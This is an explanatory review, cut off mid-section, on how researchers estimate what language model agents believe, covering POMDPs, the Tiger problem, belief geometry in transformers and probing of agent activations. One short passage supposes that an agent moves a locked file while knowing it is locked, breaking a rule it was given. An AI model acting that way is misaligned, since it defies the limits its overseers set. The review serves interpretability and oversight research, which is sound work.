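# Estimating what a language model agent believes from its reasoning text and activations

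## What is a belief state, and why does a language model agent not store one?

A language model agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads a text that records what has happened so far, may write some reasoning, and emits an action such as a shell command or a click on a web page. The result comes back as more text, and the loop starts again. People use such agents for software engineering, web navigation and research. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) notes that in all three, the agent observes only part of the situation it acts in. For example, a coding agent sees the files it has opened and the output of the tests it has run, but can only infer what the rest of the system is like.

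A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done. The idea comes from operations research and robotics, where engineers write a program that computes this distribution and keeps it in memory. Nobody writes such a program for an ordinary language model agent, and nothing inside the agent is labeled "belief", so researchers have to estimate what it believes from the text it writes or from the model's activations.

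### Deciding without seeing the state

The standard formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it with the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot's wheels slip, its sensors misclassify junctions, and many corridors look alike. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth.

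A POMDP describes this situation with a set of states $S$ (the ways the world could be), a set of actions $A$ and a set of observations. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent never sees the state itself, only observations, and the observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

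An agent that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Remembering the single most probable state is better, but still not enough: a lost robot should sometimes stop and read a sign, and a best guess carries no trace of being lost. So the belief state, written $b$, keeps a probability $b(s)$ for every state. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

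$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is the prediction step, which updates the old probabilities for the effects of the action before the agent considers the new observation. Multiplying by $O$ is the correction step, which gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The denominator rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step, which gives wrong probabilities whenever an action can change the state.

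An agent can choose actions from its belief $b$ as well as it could from its whole history. The expected immediate reward for an action is the average of $R(s,a)$ weighted by $b(s)$. The belief and the action also determine the probability of each next observation and the belief that would follow it. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic. This property lets Kaelbling and colleagues split the controller into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which uses the belief to choose an action.

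### The Tiger problem

Their best-known example has two states. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and the agent hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again.

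At the start, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.50. Suppose the agent listens and the growl comes from the left. "Tiger left" now has weight 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.425, and "tiger right" has weight 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. A second growl from the left gives weights of 0.7225 and 0.0225, and the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to about 0.97.

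After one growl, opening the right-hand door would score 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, which is much worse than losing 1 point to listen again. After two growls, opening it would score about +6.7. When only one decision remains, opening the door is better than listening if the probability that the tiger is on the left is above 0.90. The best guess is "the tiger is on the left" after either one growl or two, but the best action changes, so the agent needs the probabilities as well as the best guess to choose between opening and listening.

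Many histories lead to the same belief, because growls from opposite sides cancel. One growl from the left and one from the right return the belief to 0.50 in either order, and the sequence left, right, left, left produces the same belief as left, left.

### What a language model agent consists of

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current models are transformers. Nelson Elhage, on the blog Made of Bugs, uses a few lines of code to describe a transformer as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns scores. A transformer contains a stack of layers with the same structure. Every token position has its own vector of numbers, which each layer updates. Part of each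 layer, the attention mechanism, moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so a sentence near the top of a long prompt can affect a word at the bottom.

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel, where each layer adds its results and later layers can read them. Activations is the general word for the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some fact, such as whether a certain file is locked, from another model's activations.

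Turning the language model into an agent takes a little more software around it. Chattopadhayay and Halder write the result as a policy. Let $h$ be the history of actions and observations, $\phi$ the procedure that formats it as a prompt, and $\psi$ the procedure that picks an action out of the model's reply $y$. Then

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \Pr\big[\psi(y) = a\big], \qquad y \sim q(\cdot \mid \phi(h))$$

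where $q$ is the language model. If the model writes reasoning before its action, researchers call that text the chain of thought. In the formula it belongs to $y$, and depending on the software it may or may not go back into the next prompt.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes a small environment built for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, in which the agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive and must never touch a locked file. The first observation lists which files are locked. Occasionally, a background job flips the lock of a random file and announces which file it flipped, but not the new value. Suppose beta.log starts out locked and two announcements name it. The file is now locked again, but no line of the prompt states this, so the agent has to work it out from the history by counting the flips.

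### Where a robot has a variable, the agent has a transcript

A robot that runs the update rule above stores its belief in a variable, so a programmer can print the belief at any point and doesn't have to infer it. *Class Meeting 03*, from the University of Chicago's robotics course, gives the algorithm in five lines, the last of which returns the belief. In its exercise, the robot starts with a belief of 0.50 that a door is open. Its camera reports "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. The robot does nothing, the camera reports "open", and the belief rises to 0.75. The robot then pushes the door, and a push opens a closed door with probability 0.8. The prediction step raises the belief to 0.95 before the camera reports again, and a second report of "open" raises it to about 0.98.

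A language model agent does not store a belief state. Its model computes the next token from the text so far, and text is what persists from one step to the next. Serving software usually also keeps the vectors computed for earlier tokens to save time, but running the model over the same prompt would rebuild them. According to *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), the software in the common design, called ReAct after the method that introduced it, appends every action and observation to the history and leaves the model to infer the state implicitly each time it chooses an action. Add-on memory modules do store something, but according to *Belief Memory* (2026), they tend to record conclusions from noisy observations as settled facts, so the uncertainty is lost before the agent reads them back.

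Training does not give the agent a stored belief state either. A language model first learns to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then often train it as an agent with reinforcement learning. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a whole episode of this training typically receives one signal, success or failure. Neither stage scores the model on a probability distribution over hidden states. For most real tasks, nobody could write down the correct distribution to compare with, because there is no list of the possible states of a software project or a website, and the probabilities of moving between them are unknown.

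Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* that rewarding an agent for success improves its belief tracking only weakly. In one of their tasks, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and chooses among a fixed set of answers to a medical question. Reward rose during training, but their measure of how well the agent absorbed new evidence improved only a little. They also replaced everything the patient said with "Unknown". This cut the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50 before reinforcement learning and from 61.00 to 55.50 after it. The second drop is about half the first, so the trained agent did better overall and depended less on what the patient told it. It may partly have become better at reading the case description that starts every episode, but that too would earn reward without tracking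 the patient's answers.

### Why an agent can do without one

An agent can still act well without storing a belief state. The belief state is a function of the history, so an agent with its full history in the prompt can, in principle, work out the current state whenever it needs it. In the file-lock task, a short program that replays the history recovers the state of every lock exactly.

In practice, when a history grows too long for the model's context window, software cuts or summarises it. The default chat templates for the two Qwen models that Mouseli and Moayedi used also remove earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn. A conclusion the agent reached in its chain of thought at step three ("beta.log is locked again") is therefore missing at step four unless the agent repeated it in its visible reply. Chattopadhayay and Halder also argue on theoretical grounds that a language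 model agent does not choose its actions from a belief alone. Two histories that lead to the same belief are still different texts, and a language model will generally give different action probabilities for different texts, whereas an agent that acted only on the belief would give the same ones. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is, and their attempt to measure it on the Tiger problem found no suitable pairs of histories in 40 episodes.

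In their Tiger runs, GPT-4o saw only the latest observation and opened a door on its first turn in all 40 episodes, relying on a single growl with 85% accuracy instead of waiting for a second. It won 32 times and averaged −12 points. Asking the model to keep a running belief in prose changed nothing, while a version that received the exact Bayesian probabilities from an outside program listened 1.45 times on average and won 95% of its episodes. They did not test the usual design, which puts the full history in the prompt, so the result gives little evidence about whether a model can add up growls from a transcript.

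Acting well may also require less than the full belief. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best long-run policy in the Tiger problem is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than the other. An agent could follow this rule perfectly with a counter, without storing the probability 0.97 or any other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five, so the agent needs a bigger counter.

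The classical theorems show that an agent can act optimally using a belief state, but not that it must have one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) generalizes the point by examining what good performance does require. It treats prediction as betting on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If an agent's internal memory treats two histories as the same when they call for opposite bets, each with a clear margin, the agent must lose on at least one of them. An agent that seldom loses must therefore keep such histories distinct, but it can drop distinctions that never affect a bet.

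In the same paper, Nayebi proves that even perfect play on even-money bets does not in general reveal an agent's probabilities. An agent that gives an event a 60% chance places the same bet as one that gives it 90%. Recovering the probabilities requires offering the same bet at many different odds and seeing where the agent switches sides. Ordinary tasks seldom offer that range of odds. For example, an agent that opens a door in the Tiger problem shows, at most, that its belief has passed some threshold.

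A language model agent's transcript already distinguishes all histories, so it can serve as the "memory" in Nayebi's theorem, and the agent does not need to store anything further. But the next-token scores depend on the transcript only through the activation vector at the last position, so if the agent acts well, that vector must contain the relevant distinctions by the time it acts. This is some reason to look for beliefs in activations, though it guarantees only that they contain the part of the belief that the next token depends on.

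### The true state, the ideal posterior and the agent's own belief

*Robot Environment Interaction*, a set of lecture notes from St. Francis Xavier University, distinguishes the real state from the robot's internal belief. These two terms are enough for a robot with a correct model of its world, because the belief in its memory is also the one it should have. A language model agent requires a third term, because what it believes may differ from what it should believe.

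The true state is how the environment is. The experimenter knows it, and the agent may not. The ideal posterior is the belief state that Bayes' rule gives for the agent's history, using the correct transition and observation probabilities. The agent's own belief is what the agent takes to be true. The ideal posterior can favor the wrong state even when the reasoning is correct. If the tiger is on the left, two growls in a row will be heard from the right about 2% of the time. A flawless reasoner will then assign probability 0.97 to the tiger being on the right and open the left-hand door, where the tiger is. The agent's own belief can also differ from the ideal posterior. Wang, Leong and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated household whose prompt includes the latest observation, which correctly lists a knife on the table in front of it. The agent then writes in its reasoning that it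 still needs to find a knife, and goes off to search for one.

In some environments, an experiment cannot distinguish all three of the agent's belief, the ideal posterior and the true state. In the file-lock task, the history determines the state of every lock, so the ideal posterior puts probability one on the true state. An experiment there can show whether the agent agrees with the facts, but not whether it is suitably unsure of them. In tasks with noisy evidence, such as Tiger, the ideal posterior can remain uncertain about the true state.

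The agent's own belief is also the hardest of the three to determine, because no formula defines it. Zou and colleagues call the belief in their model of an agent an "analytical abstraction", a device for describing behaviour. Researchers look for the agent's belief in its answers to questions about the state, its chain of thought, its activations and its actions, and these sources may indicate different beliefs.

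Researchers estimate an agent's beliefs because its actions alone don't show why it made a mistake. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bad action can come from a wrong picture of the current state, a preference for the wrong outcome, or a failure to use correct information and preferences. Any of these could explain why GPT-4o opened a door too early. The model may have treated one growl as proof. It may have held the correct probability of 0.85 but given too little weight to the 100-point penalty. Or it may have judged both the probability and the penalty correctly and opened the door anyway. Better handling of evidence would fix only the first of these problems.

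The same ambiguity matters to anyone supervising an agent that has just moved a locked file, because the log shows the same command whatever the agent believed. The agent may have lost track of a toggle and believed the file was unlocked, or it may have believed the file was locked and broken a rule it had been given. In the second case, a clearer display of the locks would not have stopped it.

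## Why would a model trained to predict text carry beliefs in its activations?

Suppose a language model has to predict the next line of a transcript from the Tiger problem, in which the agent keeps listening and never opens a door. Before the first growl, left and right are equally likely. After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, so the next growl comes from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.75. After two growls from the left, that probability rises to about 0.83. A model that predicts all these probabilities correctly must take account of the evidence about the tiger's location in some form, although the transcript never reveals where the tiger is.

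The theory behind this example comes from computational mechanics, a field that studies the limits of prediction. The theory gives a reason to look for something like a belief state in the activations of a model trained only to predict text.

### From prediction to belief

A hidden Markov process resembles a POMDP without an agent. A hidden state changes at random from step to step and emits a token each time, and an observer sees only the tokens. For each token $x$ there is a matrix $T^{(x)}$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. With the belief written as a row vector $b$, and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones,

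$$\Pr(x \mid b) = b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}, \qquad b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The first formula multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that this state emits $x$, and adds up the results. The predicted probability is therefore linear in $b$. The second formula is Bayes' rule again. It combines the prediction and correction steps in a single multiplication, then divides by the predicted probability of the token.

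Applying the two formulas repeatedly gives the probability of any continuation, and this probability is the same after any two histories that lead to the same belief. The best prediction therefore depends on the history only through $b$. But if two beliefs give different probabilities for later tokens, a predictor that treats them alike will eventually lose accuracy, even if the next token has the same probabilities under both. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this to explain why a model trained only to predict the next token might keep information about the distant future.

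But a transformer may not have to carry the belief from one token to the next. Unlike a recurrent network, which keeps only a fixed-size state, it can recompute the belief from the earlier tokens, as Li, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026). *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes also training the transformer to predict its own next hidden state, so that it learns a belief state. The paper defines a belief state as any function of the history that predicts the future as well as the history does, so the unprocessed history also qualifies.

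The algebra also doesn't require a transformer to store the belief $b$ in a form that a linear probe can read, even though predictions are linear in $b$. A transformer's final scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so a model could store its belief on a logarithmic scale and predict just as well. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of their tasks perfectly without representing the belief linearly. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models represent it linearly.

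### Three hidden states and a fractal

The main experiment uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state mostly emits its own token. An observer starts with a probability of one third for each state. After an A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A followed by B gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), while B followed by A gives about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). The order matters, unlike with growls in the Tiger problem, because the hidden state can change between tokens.

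Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new token maps the whole triangle into a smaller region inside it, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory predicts this pattern exactly before anyone trains a network.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-number residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They computed the correct belief $b$ for every input, then used linear regression to fit a map $b \approx Wa + c$ from the final layer's activations $a$. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

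Three results suggest that the regression from 64 numbers to a triangle did not produce the fractal by accident. The fractal emerged gradually during training. The regression still worked when it was fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the center of the triangle.

Mess3 is limited as a test because its three next-token probabilities are enough to work out the belief, so a model that represented only its next prediction would also contain the belief. The same paper therefore includes a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the transformer closely matched distances between the true beliefs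 ($R^2$ = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2$ = 0.31). So the activations held information that was not needed to predict the next token. No single layer contained all of this information in linear form, so the regression succeeded only with the activations of all layers together, and a probe on one layer could have missed it.

These experiments show that the information is present, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network computes anything like Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses that question and interprets attention as moving information within the triangle of beliefs.

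### Board games and poker

Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier trained a small transformer on sequences of legal Othello moves, without ever showing it a board. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Emergent World Beliefs* that probes recovered the contents of each square from the model's activations, and that editing the activations to change a square's contents changed the moves the model predicted. As in the file-lock task, the history determines the true state, so a probe has no uncertainty to detect.

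Kamel and colleagues trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 80% of the time, and a two-layer nonlinear probe did so about 98% of the time. Although poker has hidden cards, the rank follows from cards that appear in the text, so this is closer to the Othello result than to evidence of a belief about something hidden. A nonlinear probe can also combine some of the card information itself.

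They also probed for equity, a player's chance of winning given the cards that player can see. They hid the other players' cards and trained a nonlinear probe on equity estimates from simulations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with those estimates, accounting for about a third of the variance. Equity reflects uncertainty, but it is a single number, so players with very different beliefs about their opponents' cards could have the same equity. Kamel and colleagues also prove that the probability of any future event in a POMDP is linear in the belief if the policy is fixed. To apply this result to linear probes, they have to assume that the residual stream holds the belief. They leave extracting the model's full belief about the game to future work.

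### Models trained on ordinary text

The models in these experiments were trained on data from only one process. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta trained on ordinary text. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution.

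The activations for different means lay along a smooth curve. Linear probes could distinguish nine means between 300 and 700, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. A probe trained on two neighboring means did worse on pairs further along the curve. Steering in a straight line from the activations for mean 300 towards those for mean 700 produced a much wider distribution at the halfway point, whereas steering along the curve shifted the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

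The labels for these probes were the means the experimenters used to generate the numbers. High accuracy therefore shows that the model's estimate of the mean can be read from its activations, but not how unsure the model is of that estimate. The standard deviation also traces a curve in the activations, but it describes how widely the numbers scatter, and a model could be certain of its value.

In another test, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. A Bayesian observer who assumes that the distribution never changes would average all the numbers, and after another 1,000 would still estimate the mean at only 500. The model moved to 700 much faster. An observer who allowed for sudden changes would also move faster, so this doesn't show that the model updates irrationally. The ideal posterior depends on the process the observer assumes, and nobody told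 the model which process generated the numbers.

Testing for similar beliefs about ordinary prose is harder, because nobody knows its hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In five of the 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. None of the three control groups, made by combining features at random, showed this advantage. Only one of the five also had supporting evidence from steering. Its corners seem to correspond to grammatical person, but it showed the predictive advantage only near the corners, whereas a belief that mixes several possibilities should show it in the interior. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

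### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Developers can also train a model to behave as if it held the right beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied versions of Gemma-2-9B on a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user, who then reveals their favorite. The user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price are fixed but hidden. One version was trained to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian program, and another was trained on the user's true choices, which cannot always be predicted from the evidence so far. The first agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to chance.

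The probes targeted the three parts of Bayes' rule. The prior was the belief after four rounds, the posterior was the belief after five, and the size of the change between two rounds served as a proxy for the likelihood. The prior and posterior were scored by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian program's distribution, which is zero for a perfect match. A uniform guess at the prior scores between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the preference.

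| Model | Prior (lower is better) | Posterior (lower is better) | Likelihood update (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Bayesian program | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Trained on true choices | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The same probes found almost nothing in the original model. At least on this task, the model's readable belief about a user's preferences therefore came from fine-tuning rather than ordinary text prediction.

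A closer match between the decoded and correct beliefs did not go with a closer match between the recommendations. The researchers write that they "cannot tell from the probes whether the belief is causally involved". To find out, they averaged activations from cases with a strong belief about one preference and mixed the average into the activations during other conversations. They then tested whether the recommendation changed or stayed the same as the new belief required. Balanced accuracy was 0.77 for the Bayesian-trained model and 0.52, close to chance, for the model trained on true choices, although that model's beliefs were also decodable. Even in the Bayesian-trained model, the intervention stopped working in the upper layers, where the probes could still decode the belief.

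Tsvilodub and colleagues also passed the decoded beliefs to the Bayesian program's exact decision rule. This raised agreement with the program from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model and from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true choices. The second model thus encoded more about the user than its recommendations reflected. Decodability is only one criterion for calling a representation a belief, and the two models differ on another.

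### From text to an environment

An agent meets few of the conditions under which the original argument is exact. The theory describes optimal prediction, but language models predict imperfectly. The processes in Shai and colleagues' experiments also had only three to five hidden states, whereas twenty files that can each be locked or unlocked have more than a million joint states. The residual stream of a typical language model has only a few thousand numbers. A model might need only twenty separate probabilities if the locks are independent, but in general it would have to compress the belief, and the theory doesn't yet predict what it would discard.

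The hidden states in the argument include those of the process that produces the text. Pretraining text comes from many different sources, as Ray, Riechers and Shai emphasize in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, so a model has to work out what kind of source it is reading and what state that source is in. Much of this corresponds to nothing in an agent's environment. If a system administrator writes a log while wrongly believing that beta.log is unlocked, the best prediction of the administrator's next command depends more on that belief than on whether the file is locked. A model that predicts such text well may represent what the writer thinks, what is true, both, or only wording habits that correlate with them.

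An environment can nevertheless be part of the process that produces the text. An agent's transcript includes tool outputs from the environment, and predicting them well would require tracking the environment's state. Models can do some of this for unfamiliar processes. Following a method by Balcells and colleagues, Li and colleagues gave three open Qwen models streams of 20,000 tokens from hidden Markov processes the models hadn't seen before, and linear probes recovered the belief states from the residual stream. But an agent rarely sees 20,000 tokens from a new environment before it has to act. It also has to produce only its own part of the transcript, since the software supplies the observations.

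Further training can also make a model stop using information that it still represents. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on processes with two hidden variables, then trained them to choose actions for which only one variable mattered. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of the belief about the other variable that helps predict the next token was still 98% as decodable as before, but that variable's influence on the model's decisions had fallen to 15% of its earlier level. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the original model reached the same reward and left the influence intact. By analogy, an agent rewarded only for emptying a folder might still have readable information in its activations about which files are locked, even if its commands no longer depend on that information.

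In those experiments the model made a single decision, and its action never went back into the context, whereas an agent's actions change both the environment and the text it reads next.

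## How is an agent's picture of its surroundings read from its activations?

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an agent in the file-lock task takes beta.log to be locked. The experimenter runs the agent through many episodes and, each time it is about to act, saves the activation vector $a$ at a chosen layer and token. The environment's records supply a label for each vector, "locked" or "unlocked". The experimenter then trains a probe to predict the label from the vector, using some of the episodes, and tests it on the rest. The simplest probe computes

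$$p(\text{locked} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + c)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$. If the result for a new vector is 0.9, the experimenter takes 0.9 as an estimate of the agent's belief that the file is locked. The labels describe the environment rather than the agent, however, so even an accurate probe may misstate what the agent believes.

The experimenter also has to choose which token and layers to read. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probed models playing games with hidden information, such as an opponent's private card. They read activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes its next token, and in the middle layers, where earlier research had found most of the high-level information about meaning. They also trained the same kind of predictor on the raw facts in the prompt,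 without the language model. It identified the opponent's type at close to chance, so the probe was detecting something the model had computed.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

The probe in the formula is linear because it adds up the activations with fixed weights. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

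Many researchers prefer linear probes because, as *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) explains, a nonlinear probe may solve the task itself. If the activations only recorded which lock announcements had appeared, an MLP could learn to count the flips, and its output would be a conclusion the agent had never reached. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) checks for this by training a second MLP on shuffled labels, which measures how much the probe can achieve through its own capacity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a more general doubt by noting that people can find jet streams in a climate model's output, but this doesn't mean that the model understands them.

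A linear probe can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong labels. In the Othello model, linear probes that labeled each square black, white or empty were right only about 75% of the time, while MLP probes reached almost 99%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached more than 99%, because the model encodes the board linearly relative to the current player.

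A probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original Othello paper, MLP probes labeled about 74% of squares correctly even when the network had random weights.

On some tasks, an MLP probe does little better than a linear one. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probed models for information about students' misconceptions and mathematical concepts, and the MLP beat the linear probe by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the best-known experiment on a language model agent, the difference was more than ten times as large.

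### Decoding a map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids toward a goal. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and from empty rooms to mazes. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token per cell and letters marking the agent and the goal. The model wrote its reasoning and then moved up, down, left or right.

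The researchers saved the residual stream at the three formatting tokens between the end of the prompt and the start of the reasoning, mostly using layer 15. They trained one probe for all cells, which took the saved activations and a cell's coordinates $(x, y)$ and labeled the cell as agent, goal, wall, open, or outside the grid. Running the probe on every pair of coordinates produced what they call a cognitive map.

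The MLP probe was far more accurate than the linear probe at every grid size, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. On 11×11 grids, the paper's text reports accuracies of 75.7% for the MLP probe and 39.1% for the linear probe, but its chart shows 74.7% and 31.6%. The 39.1% in the text is probably a mistake, because the chart shows that figure for the linear probe on 15×15 grids.

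That conclusion doesn't follow, because their linear probe could not have drawn an accurate map from any activations. Its score for "wall" has the form

$$w \cdot a + u x + v y + c$$

and the scores for the other labels have the same form with different weights. The activations $a$ raise or lower a score by the same amount in every cell. Whatever the activations contain, the cells that such a probe labels "wall" must form a single block without holes or dents, whereas the real walls run around the edge of the grid and are scattered inside it. In an MLP, the effect of the coordinates can depend on the activations.

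When the same researchers probed for the number of steps to the goal, which requires no cell coordinates, the linear probe was off by 3.4 steps on average and the MLP by 3.2. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) also found linear information about the positions of objects. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes work by Nolte and colleagues that found linear information about the layout of mazes in transformers trained to solve them. Training a separate linear probe for each cell, as with the squares of the Othello board, would be a fairer test of GPT-OSS-20B.

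### A blurred agent and a blurred goal

The MLP's map was blurred. On 11×11 grids, it labeled the agent's true cell "agent" 85% of the time, but only 21% of the cells it labeled "agent" were correct. It therefore marked about four cells per grid as the agent and, by the same calculation, five or six as the goal. On average, these cells were only 1.1 steps from the true agent and 1.5 from the true goal.

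The probe's most probable cell for the agent was the correct one in 83% of 7×7 grids but only 40% of 15×15 grids. Its most probable cell for the goal was correct in 80% of 7×7 grids and 20% of 15×15 grids.

Some of the blur probably comes from how the probe was trained rather than from the agent's uncertainty about where things are. A grid has only one agent cell and often dozens of open cells, so Arghal and colleagues balanced the training data by making the rare labels more common. This encourages the probe to label too many cells "agent". Suppose a grid has 60 open cells, and a probe trained on equal numbers of both labels gives "agent" and "open" equal probability for some cell. At the real frequencies, "open" would be about 60 times as likely. Researchers would have to correct the probe's outputs for this before treating them as degrees of belief.

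### The map fades after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also probed the tokens between the end of the model's reasoning and its answer. The map read from these tokens was 60% accurate overall, compared with 75% for the map read before the reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| True agent cells found | 85% | 55% |
| "Agent" labels that were correct | 21% | 5% |
| True goal cells found | 83% | 56% |
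| "Goal" labels that were correct | 15% | 4% |
| Open cells found | 81% | 51% |
| Walls found | 68% | 68% |

The number of cells marked as the agent rose from about four per grid to about eleven. Decoding of the walls may have remained accurate because a probe can label the outer ones from their coordinates, using little information from the activations. In a later study of a grid with a key and a door, Okcu and colleagues found a similar decline, with the share of positions decoded to within one cell falling from 95.5% to 60.8%.

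According to Arghal and colleagues, the model needs a map of the whole grid less once its reasoning has settled on a move, so its activations come to represent the move instead. To test this, they trained a plan decoder, a small transformer that predicts the agent's next ten moves from the activations at the same three tokens. The decoder outputs all ten moves at once, so it can't use its earlier predictions to work out later ones.

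The decoder predicted the next move correctly 40% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 54% using activations from after it. For the next four moves together, accuracy was 13% before and 9% after. This fits the idea that the activations move from a rough plan to a single decision. But with a two-layer decoder instead of a four-layer one, the activations from after the reasoning gave better predictions for up to four moves, and those from before it did better only at five.

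The evidence that the model plans its route is also weaker than it looks. Random guessing would get four moves right only 0.4% of the time, but a decoder could beat that by predicting the same move four times, because routes through open space often continue in the same direction. The decoder might also infer a likely route from the rough positions of the agent and the goal, even if the model hasn't planned one.

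The map may also seem to fade because the probe is applied to the wrong tokens. The grid is still in the prompt after the model has reasoned about it, and attention can retrieve information from there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism in which a later token carries a pointer to an earlier one and uses it to retrieve the information stored there. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that linear probes on single tokens were near chance at predicting a model's final answer from its reasoning, while probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded.

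The plan decoder's results support this explanation. Arghal and colleagues note that by the end of the reasoning, the model gives its chosen action a probability close to one. Yet the decoder identified that action only 54% of the time, or 66% in its two-layer version. The model could still produce the action, so either the information was in activations the decoder didn't read or the decoder couldn't extract it. The same could be true of the map, which makes its lower accuracy after reasoning poor evidence that the model has lost track of the grid. Probing the grid's tokens and the reasoning text as well would help to settle whether it has.

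### Comparing the agent's moves with the map

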